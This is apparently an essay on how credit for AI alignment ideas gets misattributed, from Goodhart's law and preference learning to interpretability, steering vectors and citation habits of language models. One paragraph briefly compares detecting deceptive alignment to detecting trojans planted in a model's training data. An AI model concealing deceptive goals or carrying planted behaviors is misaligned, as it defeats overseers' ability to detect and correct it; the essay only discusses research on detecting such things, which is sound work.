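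Goodhart's law, an older example from outside alignment, is also known by words its author didn't write. In alignment, it explains why a system trained to maximize a score may stop doing what the score was supposed to measure. Researchers commonly quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI article by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, opens with this wording, which it introduces with "famously says." Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, never put it that way. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes.

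The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. She had found the law in the work of the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, whom she mentioned. Hoskin had written in 1996 that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern improved the rhythm, but Hoskin's version already covered measures in general rather than only economic regularities. People who correct the quotation by crediting Strathern are right about the wording, but they usually leave out Hoskin, which is itself an example of the palimpsestic syndrome.

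The new wording also changed the claim. Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and inflation, that breaks down when a government tries to exploit it. Hoskin's and Strathern's version is broader and applies to examination grades, hospital waiting times and the reward signal of an AI system. Alignment researchers mostly mean the broader claim, which Goodhart wasn't the first to notice. In 1956, V. F. Ridgway described how performance measures distort the work of organizations, and the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators in the 1970s.

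Within alignment, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant made Goodhart's law more precise in a 2018 paper that distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors in the measurement. A relationship between the measure and the goal that holds in ordinary cases may break down in extreme ones. Changing the measure may not affect the goal if the measure doesn't cause it. Other people may also game the measure once they know about it. Manheim and Garrabrant kept Goodhart's name, which now covers much that he never wrote.

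### Who made it work?

Learning from human preferences belongs to a different group, because the cited text is known for an experiment. The usual source is the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and five co-authors. Their system showed a person two video clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to predict the answers by assigning every moment of behavior a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

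P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The system then learned behavior that earned a high predicted reward. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to specify with a formula.

Statisticians call this equation the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published it in 1929 as a way of rating chess players, so this part of the method is itself an example of Stigler's law.

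The general method of learning behavior from preferences was about six years old in 2017. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, working in France, presented one version at a European machine-learning conference in 2011. A German group that included Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier presented another at the same conference. This looks like independent, simultaneous discovery. Christiano and his co-authors list about ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and they say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of Akrour's. They describe their main contribution as scaling the method up to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error. Akrour's group had worked on small problems and relied on hand-coded features.

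The later literature isn't always so precise. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, introduces reinforcement learning from human feedback with citations to Christiano's paper and a 2020 paper on summarizing text. Those citations correctly identify the techniques that OpenAI built on, but the idea itself is several years older, which a reader could learn from Christiano's paper. The citations are fair as credit for demonstrating the method, which mattered a great deal because a method that had worked on small problems became one that developers could apply to large models.

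The usual credit for AI safety via debate, by contrast, is correct. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in a 2018 paper with that title. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The researchers hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one, so that the judge could supervise systems that know far more than a human does.

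They supported this with a result from the theory of computation. A judge limited to polynomial time, roughly the computation feasible in practice, can check answers to problems in the class NP if a single system supplies the proof. With two systems debating optimally, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly. When two debaters with opposing answers chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

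The same three people stated, named and argued for the proposal, made it precise and demonstrated it, all in one paper. The idea has forerunners if one defines it loosely. Courts have long relied on opposing advocates, and complexity theorists had studied weak judges with two competing provers since the 1980s. But nobody is known to have proposed training AI systems this way before 2018, and people who cite the paper usually cite it for that proposal.

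### What hand-picked cases can't show

These six cases can't show how common misattribution is, because they were chosen for their interesting histories. Suppose people credit 190 of a field's 200 named ideas correctly. Someone who collected the six most surprising attributions could easily find six errors and conclude that the field nearly always credits the wrong person, when it does so only 5 percent of the time. The same problem affects every list of examples of Stigler's law. Adding debate doesn't solve it, because that case was chosen for its clean history.

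The search is also biased toward finding errors of credit, because it can turn up an earlier statement but can't prove that none exists. People search more for the origins of popular ideas, so they will tend to find more forerunners for them than for obscure ideas with equally long histories. lukeprog looked for early statements, found many, and concluded that such ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind over decades. He may well be right, but a timeline built this way would have suggested this conclusion whether or not it was true.

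Some of the record is also unavailable. The Extropians list began in 1991, and lukeprog wrote that its subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private. Wei Dai then found that the public archive went back to 1996, and lukeprog conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. The archive is still missing several years of conversation among the people whose ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. There is also little demand for this kind of research. Wei Dai told lukeprog that the timeline probably hadn't been worth his time, because most readers of the forum had little interest in history for its own sake.

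A fair estimate would need a different method. Researchers could draw concepts at random from the LessWrong wiki, decide beforehand what counts as the same idea, spend equal effort on each concept, and have two people judge every case independently. Nobody seems to have done this.

| Idea | Earliest statement found | Usual credit | What the credited text contributed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
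| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959; he also cites his 1951 review | Good, 1965 | Fuller argument, full name | Right person, late date |
| Instrumental convergence | Minsky's example, by 2000; general claim by Omohundro | Omohundro and Bostrom | General argument (Omohundro); name and careful statement (Bostrom) | Different contribution |
| Inner alignment | Similar idea from Wei Dai, 2003; "daemons" on Arbital, about 2016 | Hubinger and co-authors, 2019 | Names and definitions | Different contribution |
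| The word "corrigibility" | Miles, May 2014 | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Definition and proofs, but not the word | Error |
| Learning from human preferences | Two groups, 2011 | Christiano and co-authors, 2017 | Demonstration at scale | Different contribution |
| Best-known wording of Goodhart's law | Hoskin, 1996; polished by Strathern, 1997 | Goodhart, 1975 | A narrower claim in other words | Error |
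| AI safety via debate (comparison case) | Irving and co-authors, 2018 | The same | All five contributions | Credit holds up |

Two of the six usual credits are wrong. One is for the name Miles gave to a concept, and the other is for a sentence that Goodhart didn't write. Three more are correct as credit for a name, a general argument, a definition or a demonstration, and are wrong only if a reader takes them to mean that nobody had the idea before. For the intelligence explosion, people credit the right man but date the idea about six years too late. In none of the six cases does someone who only explained an idea get all the credit for it.

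## Does the split between forums and academic papers misplace credit?

Writers can only cite work they know about, and alignment researchers have long published both on forums and in academic journals and conferences, whose readers only partly overlap. Citation customs also differed. In *Situate Your Essay*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an academic norm that a paper should cite the closest earlier work on its topic as well as the sources that influenced it. He thinks public essayists badly need such a norm, and for years the forums mostly lacked one too. A forum writer who hadn't read earlier philosophers who had worked on the topic saw no reason to look for them. An academic reading the same post would expect it to mention any close forerunner and, if it mentioned none, might conclude that none existed.

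### The Sequences and the philosophers

The Sequences are several hundred blog posts on rationality, science and philosophy that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, matched many of the posts to academic work. Yudkowsky cited little and preferred to work out philosophy for himself. Muehlhauser expected this to make some readers think the Sequences were more original than they were, and others think LessWrong's views were more parochial than they were. He also expected that people who wanted to read further would have trouble finding the relevant literature.

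Some of the matches were obvious, since the posts on evolution, probability and cognitive bias cover textbook material. Fewer readers would know that Yudkowsky's conclusion about free will is standard compatibilism, the view that free will is possible in a deterministic universe. Muehlhauser also listed work he thought Yudkowsky hadn't come across at the time of writing. His main example was a decision theory.

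Decision theorists study how an agent should choose, and often test their theories on Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because the choice can't change what the boxes contain, and both together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. But if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000.

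Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, set out in 2009 and 2010, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been developing a similar variant of causal decision theory since 2003. According to Muehlhauser, both draw the problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and both add a node for the process by which the agent decides. Spohn calls it an intention node and Yudkowsky calls it a logical node. Both then look for the value of this node that gives the highest expected utility. The prediction and the action both depend on the node, so an agent that sets it to "take one box" should expect to find the million.

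The first person to comment, probably Wei Dai, agreed that the theories look very similar but thought Spohn had lacked something important. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In 2003, Spohn had tried to show that rational players could cooperate even if they play only once. The commenter thought Spohn had no good argument for this because he didn't think of a decision as the output of an algorithm. Two players running the same algorithm on the same problem will get the same output, just as two calculators agree on 5 + 7 without affecting each other, so each player can conclude that if it cooperates, the other will too.

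Yudkowsky corrected a different detail, Muehlhauser's claim that both theories sever the causal links leading into the decision node. Yudkowsky replied that his own theory leaves them in place. An agent that knows its own algorithm learns nothing more about the output from whatever caused the algorithm, so this knowledge "screens off" the earlier causes. Muehlhauser remembered Yudkowsky saying "severing" at a whiteboard, but he checked his recording of the session, found that he had misremembered, and amended the post.

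Muehlhauser's claim that Spohn had "previously discovered" Yudkowsky's theory is therefore too strong. Spohn was the first to add the node and use it this way, but not the first to explain why two separate agents' choices might be linked. LessWrong users had discussed the theory for years before anyone there noticed Spohn's work. Muehlhauser and another user each found it independently in the summer of 2012.

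Yudkowsky also disagreed with the post's premise. He wrote that he had never met anyone who thought the Sequences were more original than they were, and that he had named his sources wherever he reported standard science. He argued that philosophers have written so much that one can find a conclusion resembling almost anything, and that most of the substance is in the arguments, the exact form of the conclusion and what one does with it. He had acknowledged Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", an informal case for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, as a forerunner of his own theory. But he didn't accept that people who favored cooperation without being able to formalize why had invented that theory before him.

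Muehlhauser answered that, in his experience, people usually overrated the originality of the Sequences. A user in the same discussion had just named two ideas as Yudkowsky's own, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI (AI designed to be safe and beneficial). Other users traced the first to Good, and one reported that Yudkowsky himself credited the second to Bostrom. Yudkowsky reported that a long-time user, after reading Muehlhauser's post, had announced on Twitter that the Sequences were "mostly not original", which Yudkowsky called false. The user explained that he had meant to recommend the Sequences to people who imagined them to be a million-word work of revelation.

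Nobody surveyed readers, and each man may have been right about some of them. People who know only the forum are likely to give Yudkowsky too much credit, while people who hear that academics had the ideas first may give him too little. One reader who had never read the Sequences wrote that the post made him less likely to read them or to donate to the Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser ran. Muehlhauser added a note saying that most of the content in the Sequences was probably original.

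Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had done fairly well at citing what he drew on, and that most of Muehlhauser's references were to similar or independently invented ideas, which is the same distinction Hanson makes. Yudkowsky apparently owed nothing to Spohn, so he wasn't concealing a debt, but readers still needed someone to tell them about Spohn's work.

### Two names for one field

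The dispute over interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, involved many more people. In early 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued on the Alignment Forum that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" existing work. He said their community was small and held together by personal relationships and the forum, and that its members often advised newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading the literature.

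Casper's most detailed example was about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Chris Olah and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020 and used "superposition" for the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. But machine-learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and in 2016 Sanjeev Arora and his co-authors had applied the words "polysemous" and "superposition" to the lists of numbers that represent words with several meanings. Casper acknowledged that Olah's group seemed to know the literature on entanglement and that a 2022 follow-up discussed it much more thoroughly. He was more worried that the new vocabulary had split researchers into two groups working on the same problem, each missing the other's methods.

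Entanglement and superposition aren't quite the same idea, though. Much of the work on entanglement is about separating the factors behind the data, such as the shape of an object and the lighting. Superposition is an explanation of why a network would mix features. The 2016 paper on words is closer to superposition, because it treats the representation of an ambiguous word as a sum of the representations of its meanings.

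Some of Casper's other comparisons were weaker. He called detecting deceptive alignment almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data. A commenter thought this was a big stretch, because deception depends on a model's reasoning and doesn't have to produce drastically different behavior. Another thought a convincing charge would need an older paper with the same points and very similar experiments.

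That is a reasonable standard for reinvention, but a missing citation can be a fault even when the work is new. Safety researchers developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network. One reader asked why nobody had engaged with Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, whose research seemed closely related. One of the developers replied that they had known Geiger's work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in the forum post. They expected to cite it in the formal paper.

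Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain how the two communities formed. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits, groups of components that together perform some task, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The distinction was real in computer vision. But in 2021 the researchers around Olah, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which another community had been analyzing since about 2016. That community studied neurons, attention and internal representations, and had held a popular workshop since 2018. In their work on language, the newcomers continued the goals and methods of an existing field.

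The term "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings. Strictly, it means research that explains a model through its causal mechanisms. More loosely, it means any research on a model's internals. It can also mean any work by the community that grew out of alignment, or all interpretability research. When people use it for the community's work, whether a paper counts as mechanistic depends on who wrote it, and similar work by outsiders is easily left out of the field's history. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022.

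Their clearest example of misplaced credit is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In his popular guide, Neel Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and co-authors, but Jesse Vig's group and Geiger's group had each applied it to neural networks in 2020. The case for misattribution is stronger here than with entanglement, because a procedure is easier to identify than an idea. However, the credit went to a later academic paper rather than to the forums, and Nanda didn't even classify that paper as mechanistic in his guide.

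Most of the other complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected are tweets. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was again "that time of the year when we reinvent probing". Probing is a method of testing what information a model's internal states contain. The people complaining knew the older literature well, but many had helped write it, so they weren't neutral. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from that community too, although they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

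Their history also makes the mutual ignorance look less like arrogance. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many academics didn't know this community existed. The newcomers may have taken the academics' silence for lack of interest. Later, many established academics adopted the newcomers' label, "mechanistic", for their own work because it attracted students and funding. That gave them some of the label's benefit, but it doesn't correct the record of who did what first.

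The communities have since grown closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has Casper, Nanda and Geiger among its co-authors, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Co-authors presumably know about each other's work, though they may not cite it any better elsewhere.

In *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026), a researcher looks back on urging forum writers in 2022 to discuss related work. At the time, for example, Nanda's forum post on how a small network does modular arithmetic had no related work section. Some people told the researcher that academia had nothing of value for them. Others disliked writing these sections because they felt forced to share credit with academics. This is direct evidence from alignment that feelings about credit affected what people wanted to cite,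 but it is one person's memory of a few unnamed colleagues.

By 2026 the same researcher saw less need for the campaign, because alignment had become more academic. The researcher had also concluded, after reviewing papers for machine-learning conferences, that many related-work sections flagrantly misrepresent the work they cite. Such a section may name the originator of an idea but mislead readers about what that person did.

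### Do academics overlook the forums?

*Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* also says that academics were missing a lot of good work by independent safety researchers. Examples of this are harder to find. The best candidate is steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it.

In May 2023 Alex Turner and his co-authors described a simple way to make such vectors in a forum post. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations in later runs:

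h′ = h + c(h₁ − h₂)

Here h is the activation at some point in the model, h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two prompts, and c sets the strength of the effect. Turner's group called this kind of intervention "activation engineering" and published a formal paper on it that August.

A year later Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified one of the model's internal features. Turner then wrote that people were giving his group's papers too little credit in a fast-growing field, and asked them to cite the work where appropriate. He also pointed out that in January 2023, after testing the idea on a few mazes, he had given it a 60 percent chance of being important for language models.

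Turner didn't name any paper that had left his work out, so his complaint is hard to check. A teaching page by Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, traces the development of activation steering through three papers, none of them by Turner's group. But any three-paper history leaves out nearly everyone, and the first of these papers dates from 2024, so the lab can't have chosen them for being first. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Turner's work on steering. A later academic comparison of steering methods also cites it, but dates it to 2024. That places it after a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and co-authors, although Turner's forum post appeared several months before that paper. The comparison makes the same kind of mistake about an academic paper from 2023, so the error looks like the result of a habit of citing the latest version rather than prejudice against forums.

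Turner's critics thought he was the one who hadn't given enough credit. When the forum post first appeared, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, commenting as Dan H, complained that it cited too little earlier work. He had partly misread it, because confusing formatting hid most of a literature review that cited 14 papers. A second commenter knew about the review but still thought the post would mislead readers by calling the technique "a new way of interacting" with language models. This commenter argued that researchers had long been finding directions inside models and pushing the models along them. The commenter thought it made little difference whether researchers found a direction by training or by averaging, or whether they changed a model's activations or its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts.

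Turner replied that the paper Hendrycks had emphasized works quite differently, because it requires additional training and alters the weights. He thanked the second commenter and said the criticism would probably improve the paper. His group acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do so without using an optimization procedure to find the vectors. A 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and co-authors had used such a procedure and had already called the results steering vectors.

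Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the technique to even older work on word vectors, which became popular in 2013 when researchers showed that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". By this account, Turner deserves credit for a simpler method, for showing that it works and for the term "activation engineering", but not for the general idea. Later in 2023, Hendrycks faced the same criticism himself. The computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper Hendrycks wrote with Zou and others on controlling models through their representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of earlier research.

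Academics sometimes credit forum posts. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published the logit lens on LessWrong. It shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post under that pseudonym, beside academic papers on similar methods. The post was probably more likely to be cited because it introduced a named tool, and people who use the tool need a way to refer to it. A loose argument from a comment thread would be much easier to absorb without a citation.

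Most of the documented mistakes involve forum writers overlooking academic work, but this doesn't show that academics are more careful. Overlooked papers are easier to detect because papers have dates and reference lists, and their authors notice when they aren't cited. An academic who picks up a forum idea second-hand may leave no trace of where it came from.

### Ideas that stay private

People in alignment have an unusual reason not to publish an idea: it may help others build dangerous systems sooner. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research for this reason. Anyone who follows this advice gives up public priority.

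Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described such a case in a 2026 comment on a forum post by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. He concluded that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, his group had discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work through their thoughts, as people do with pen and paper, why the models would be weak at acting as agents, and how to fix this. The fixes seemed like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on with theoretical work. Kulveit thought that pursuing them might have made the group's members richer and more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping staff and getting funding until 2026.

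He may be right about the incentive, but his example also shows why people are reluctant to give this kind of credit. The evidence is his own recollection three years later. At least one of the ideas was also less private than it sounds, since a 2021 paper from Google researchers described giving language models a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps. Publishing in 2023 might have brought Kulveit's group attention, but probably not priority for that idea.

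Ngo replied that communities that do give credit for restraint will be more effective in the long run. Another participant found the idea interesting but pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something. A third suggested publishing a hash of the idea, which is a short code computed from a text that can later confirm the text but doesn't reveal it. Robert Hooke did much the same in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later.

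A hash with a reliable date would prove that a text existed by then, which would settle some questions that people can't settle from memory. It wouldn't show that the idea was any good, and someone could publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the ones that came true. One commenter considered hashing ideas about making AI more capable but decided against it, because proving they had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which seemed too much work for something they didn't intend to pursue.

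## How does an idea come to be credited to the person who explained it?

The first person to publish an idea may not get the credit for it, because most people who use the idea will have learned it from somebody else. Suppose Ana proposes an idea in a long and difficult forum post, and Ben writes an explainer that names her as the source. Carla reads the explainer but never opens the post. A year later she needs the idea for a paper, remembers where she read about it and cites Ben. Dev reads Carla's paper and copies her reference to make the same point. Nobody has done anything very bad, and Ben even named Ana, but Dev's readers will probably think the idea was Ben's.

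### Where the name drops out

Carla's mistake is an example of the palimpsestic syndrome, which Merton named after parchments that people scraped clean and wrote over. The term comes from *On the Shoulders of Giants*, his 1965 book about the history of one saying. People usually credit the saying to Isaac Newton, who wrote to Robert Hooke in the 1670s that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. Merton traced it through many earlier writers to Bernard of Chartres, a twelfth-century teacher whose version survives because John of Salisbury wrote it down. The saying was already common when Newton used it, but later readers found it in his writing.

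Teachers tell students to cite what they have read, and Carla has read Ben. Her citation is accurate as a record of where she learned the idea. It becomes misattribution when she or Dev treats it as a record of who proposed the idea. Few writers make clear whether they are citing the source they learned from or the originator.

Copying a reference, as Dev did, seems to be common, at least in physics. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, of the University of California, Los Angeles, measured it by tracking misprints in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. People typing the reference from the original would seldom make the same error, so most of them must have copied it from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of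 the people who cite a paper have read it. That estimate is less certain than the evidence of copying, since someone can read a paper and still copy the reference to save time.

Carla might also forget that she had read the idea anywhere and mistake her memory of it for a new thought, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In a 1989 experiment by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, people in small groups took turns naming examples of categories, such as musical instruments. Later, each person tried to recall their own examples and to think of new ones. Between 3 and 9 percent of the answers had come from someone else in the group. The rate probably doesn't carry over to research, since naming instruments isn't much like developing an idea over several years, but the experiment shows that people can unintentionally take someone else's contribution for their own. Yudkowsky may have done this when he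 remembered coining "corrigibility", a word Robert Miles had suggested.

An originator can also lose credit because the idea succeeds. It becomes so familiar that writers stop naming a source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. People who use calculus, for example, don't cite Newton or Leibniz for it. Garfield considered this a kind of honor, and in 1975 he wrote about the advantage of being obliterated. At first nobody else gets the credit, but a newcomer who doesn't know the idea is old may credit the next person who states it memorably.

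People are more likely to credit an idea to the person who explained it if that person also gave it a good name. Those who want to know more about the idea search for its name, and they find the texts that use it rather than earlier ones that describe the same thing in other words. Someone who searches for "mesa-optimizer" will find the 2019 paper that introduced the word sooner than Yudkowsky's older page on "optimization daemons". Writers also tend to feel that a technical term needs a reference, and readers easily mistake the source of the term for the source of the idea. Nobody seems to have measured how much misattribution comes from names, though names would help explain several of the alignment cases.

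### How quickly the name can disappear

An invented example shows how small omissions add up. Suppose that each time someone retells an idea, they keep the originator's name with probability 0.7, and that nobody who learns the idea without the name ever finds it again. The chance that the name survives n retellings is then

P(n) = 0.7ⁿ

This gives the name a chance of survival slightly below one half after two retellings, 0.34 after three and 0.17 after five. If writers kept the name nine times out of ten, the chance would be 0.73 after three retellings and 0.59 after five.

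Some writers do look for a missing source, so the example is too pessimistic in one respect. Suppose that one in ten of those who learn the idea without a name finds the originator and restores the credit. Then

P(n+1) = 0.7 × P(n) + 0.1 × (1 − P(n))

The chance that a retelling names the originator is now 0.41 after three retellings and 0.31 after five, and it settles at 0.25 instead of falling to zero. A little checking keeps the name in some retellings, though most still omit it.

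The least realistic assumption is that people learn ideas along separate chains, because many learn from the same popular explainer. If a hundred writers learn an idea from Ben, and he keeps Ana's name with probability 0.7, then either all hundred start with her name or none do. The average is still 70, but the outcome depends on a single decision by Ben, so an omission in a popular explainer matters much more than one elsewhere. Nobody has measured the real probabilities for alignment. The formulas also leave out who gets credit in Ana's place, and a lost name becomes a misattribution when someone else is credited.

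### What reviews do to the papers they cite

The best large-scale evidence on Carla's mistake comes from academic review articles, which, like explainers, mainly present other people's work. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) asked what happens to a paper's citations after a review cites it. The attention might bring the paper more citations, or the review could "poach" them if later writers cite it instead of the paper.

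The researchers studied 52 journals from Annual Reviews, a publisher whose editors invite experts to survey a field, and counted everything in them as a review. For each journal, they found the 50 journals it cited most and collected everything those had published from 1990 to 2016, which gave them 5.9 million articles in 1,155 journals. The reviews had cited about 509,000 of these articles at least once and about 140,000 more than once.

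Citations rise and fall whether or not a review cites an article, typically peaking about five years after publication, and reviewers tend to choose papers that are already getting attention. A simple comparison of citations before and after a review would therefore have been misleading. McMahan and McFarland instead used a statistical model that predicted each article's citations year by year, accounting for its age, length, references, journal and subject, and for how often other writers cited it alongside papers that reviews had covered. They then looked for a break in the citation curve after a review cited the article, leaving out citations from the reviews themselves. The full data set was too large for the model, so they fitted the model to 5 percent samples. They report the results for one sample of about 144,000 articles, and other samples gave nearly the same results.

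For an article with baseline characteristics, McMahan and McFarland's model predicts about 11 percent fewer citations in every year after a review first cites it, and about 30 percent fewer after a third review. When they calculated the effect separately for every reviewed article, the median was a loss of nearly 40 percent for each review. About 30 percent of the articles could expect at least a small gain, but only about 12 percent of that group could expect their citations to more than double.

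One would see this if many researchers behaved like Carla. But the model measures only the citations that articles lose, not what writers cite instead. McMahan and McFarland point out that some writers may stop citing anyone for the idea, which is called obliteration by incorporation. Reviewers may also pick papers whose popularity is about to decline for other reasons. The controls reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

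To see which papers gain, they looked at co-citation, which is when a third paper cites two others. For each of about 6,500 reviews, they mapped how often the papers on its reference list were co-cited in the seven years before it appeared and the seven years after. They did the same for an equal number of similar articles from outside Annual Reviews. Before a review, the papers typically formed several close clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosened and more of the links ran through a handful of central papers. The average distance between papers shrank by 0.11 standard deviations more than it did for the matched articles, and clustering fell by 0.07 standard deviations more.

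The papers that gained most were already fairly central and also linked different clusters. For a paper in the top 5 percent on both counts, the model predicts a rise in centrality of a little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and most of the variation in which papers became central has other causes. Still, it suggests that a review helps papers that are useful for telling the story of a field. These needn't be the papers that stated the ideas first, and McMahan and McFarland didn't test whether they were.

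A formal review is an imperfect stand-in for a forum explainer. Its author is an invited expert, its readers are mostly researchers who publish and cite, and its long reference list lets them find the originators. An explainer may have few references and many readers who never write a paper. It could therefore draw fewer citations away from the originator than a review does, especially if researchers would rather not cite a blog post, but mislead readers more about who had the idea. The reviewed articles also came from the journals that reviewers cite most, whereas an obscure forum post may have no citations to lose and could gain its first readers from an explainer that names it. The study's database also leaves out conference proceedings, where much machine-learning research appears. The 11 and 40 percent figures therefore aren't estimates for alignment, but they are a reason not to assume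 that being summarized increases a paper's citations.

### Crowded fields

Researchers in a large field have far more to read than they can manage. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that these researchers respond by relying on papers everyone already knows. Authors cite such papers partly to show readers where new work belongs. Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

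Citations were more concentrated in years when a field published more papers. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. Their share was 11.9 percent at 50,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent at 100,000. Over the same range, the share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7 percent to slightly more than 20 percent. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

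Fields usually get older as they get larger, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they allowed for time, though they say they can't rule out other causes. Even veteran researchers cited the best-known papers more often as their fields grew, so the pattern isn't only due to newcomers who haven't learned the literature.

Concentration of citations favors the best-known paper, whether that paper introduced the idea or explained it. It can hurt originators whose ideas catch on slowly. Chu and Evans estimate from a regression that in 1980, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent of its field took a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. If an originator in a very large field doesn't become known quickly, someone else's version may become the standard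 reference and remain so. Alignment is probably still too small for the strongest of these effects, but its researchers increasingly publish in machine learning, which is large enough.

### What language models cite

Carla may no longer rely on her own memory for references. If she asks a language model, its answer will depend partly on other people's citations in its training data. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the openings of 166 papers from four leading AI conferences, with the references removed, and asked it to suggest suitable ones without searching the web. The papers had 3,066 references between them, and all had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. About 64 percent of GPT-4's suggestions were real publications, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than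 the papers' original references. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

An overlapping team, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), then tested a much larger range of subjects in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the titles, abstracts, authors, years and journals of 10,000 papers and received 274,951 suggested references. Between 40 and 50 percent of the suggestions existed in the database the team used. Of those, about 90 percent were among the most-cited tenth of papers from their field and year, and more than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the rate among the references that people had chosen. The gap remained even when the team compared the suggestions only with each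 paper's most-cited references, so it may not be due only to famous papers being easier for models to recall.

Newer models have a similar tendency. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid citation sentences in 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote replacements with the same number of references. The papers the models chose had up to about 4.5 times as many citations as those people had chosen for the same purpose. The gap was widest for references that supported a claim. It was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, for references that marked a contrast or disagreement, but for these the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

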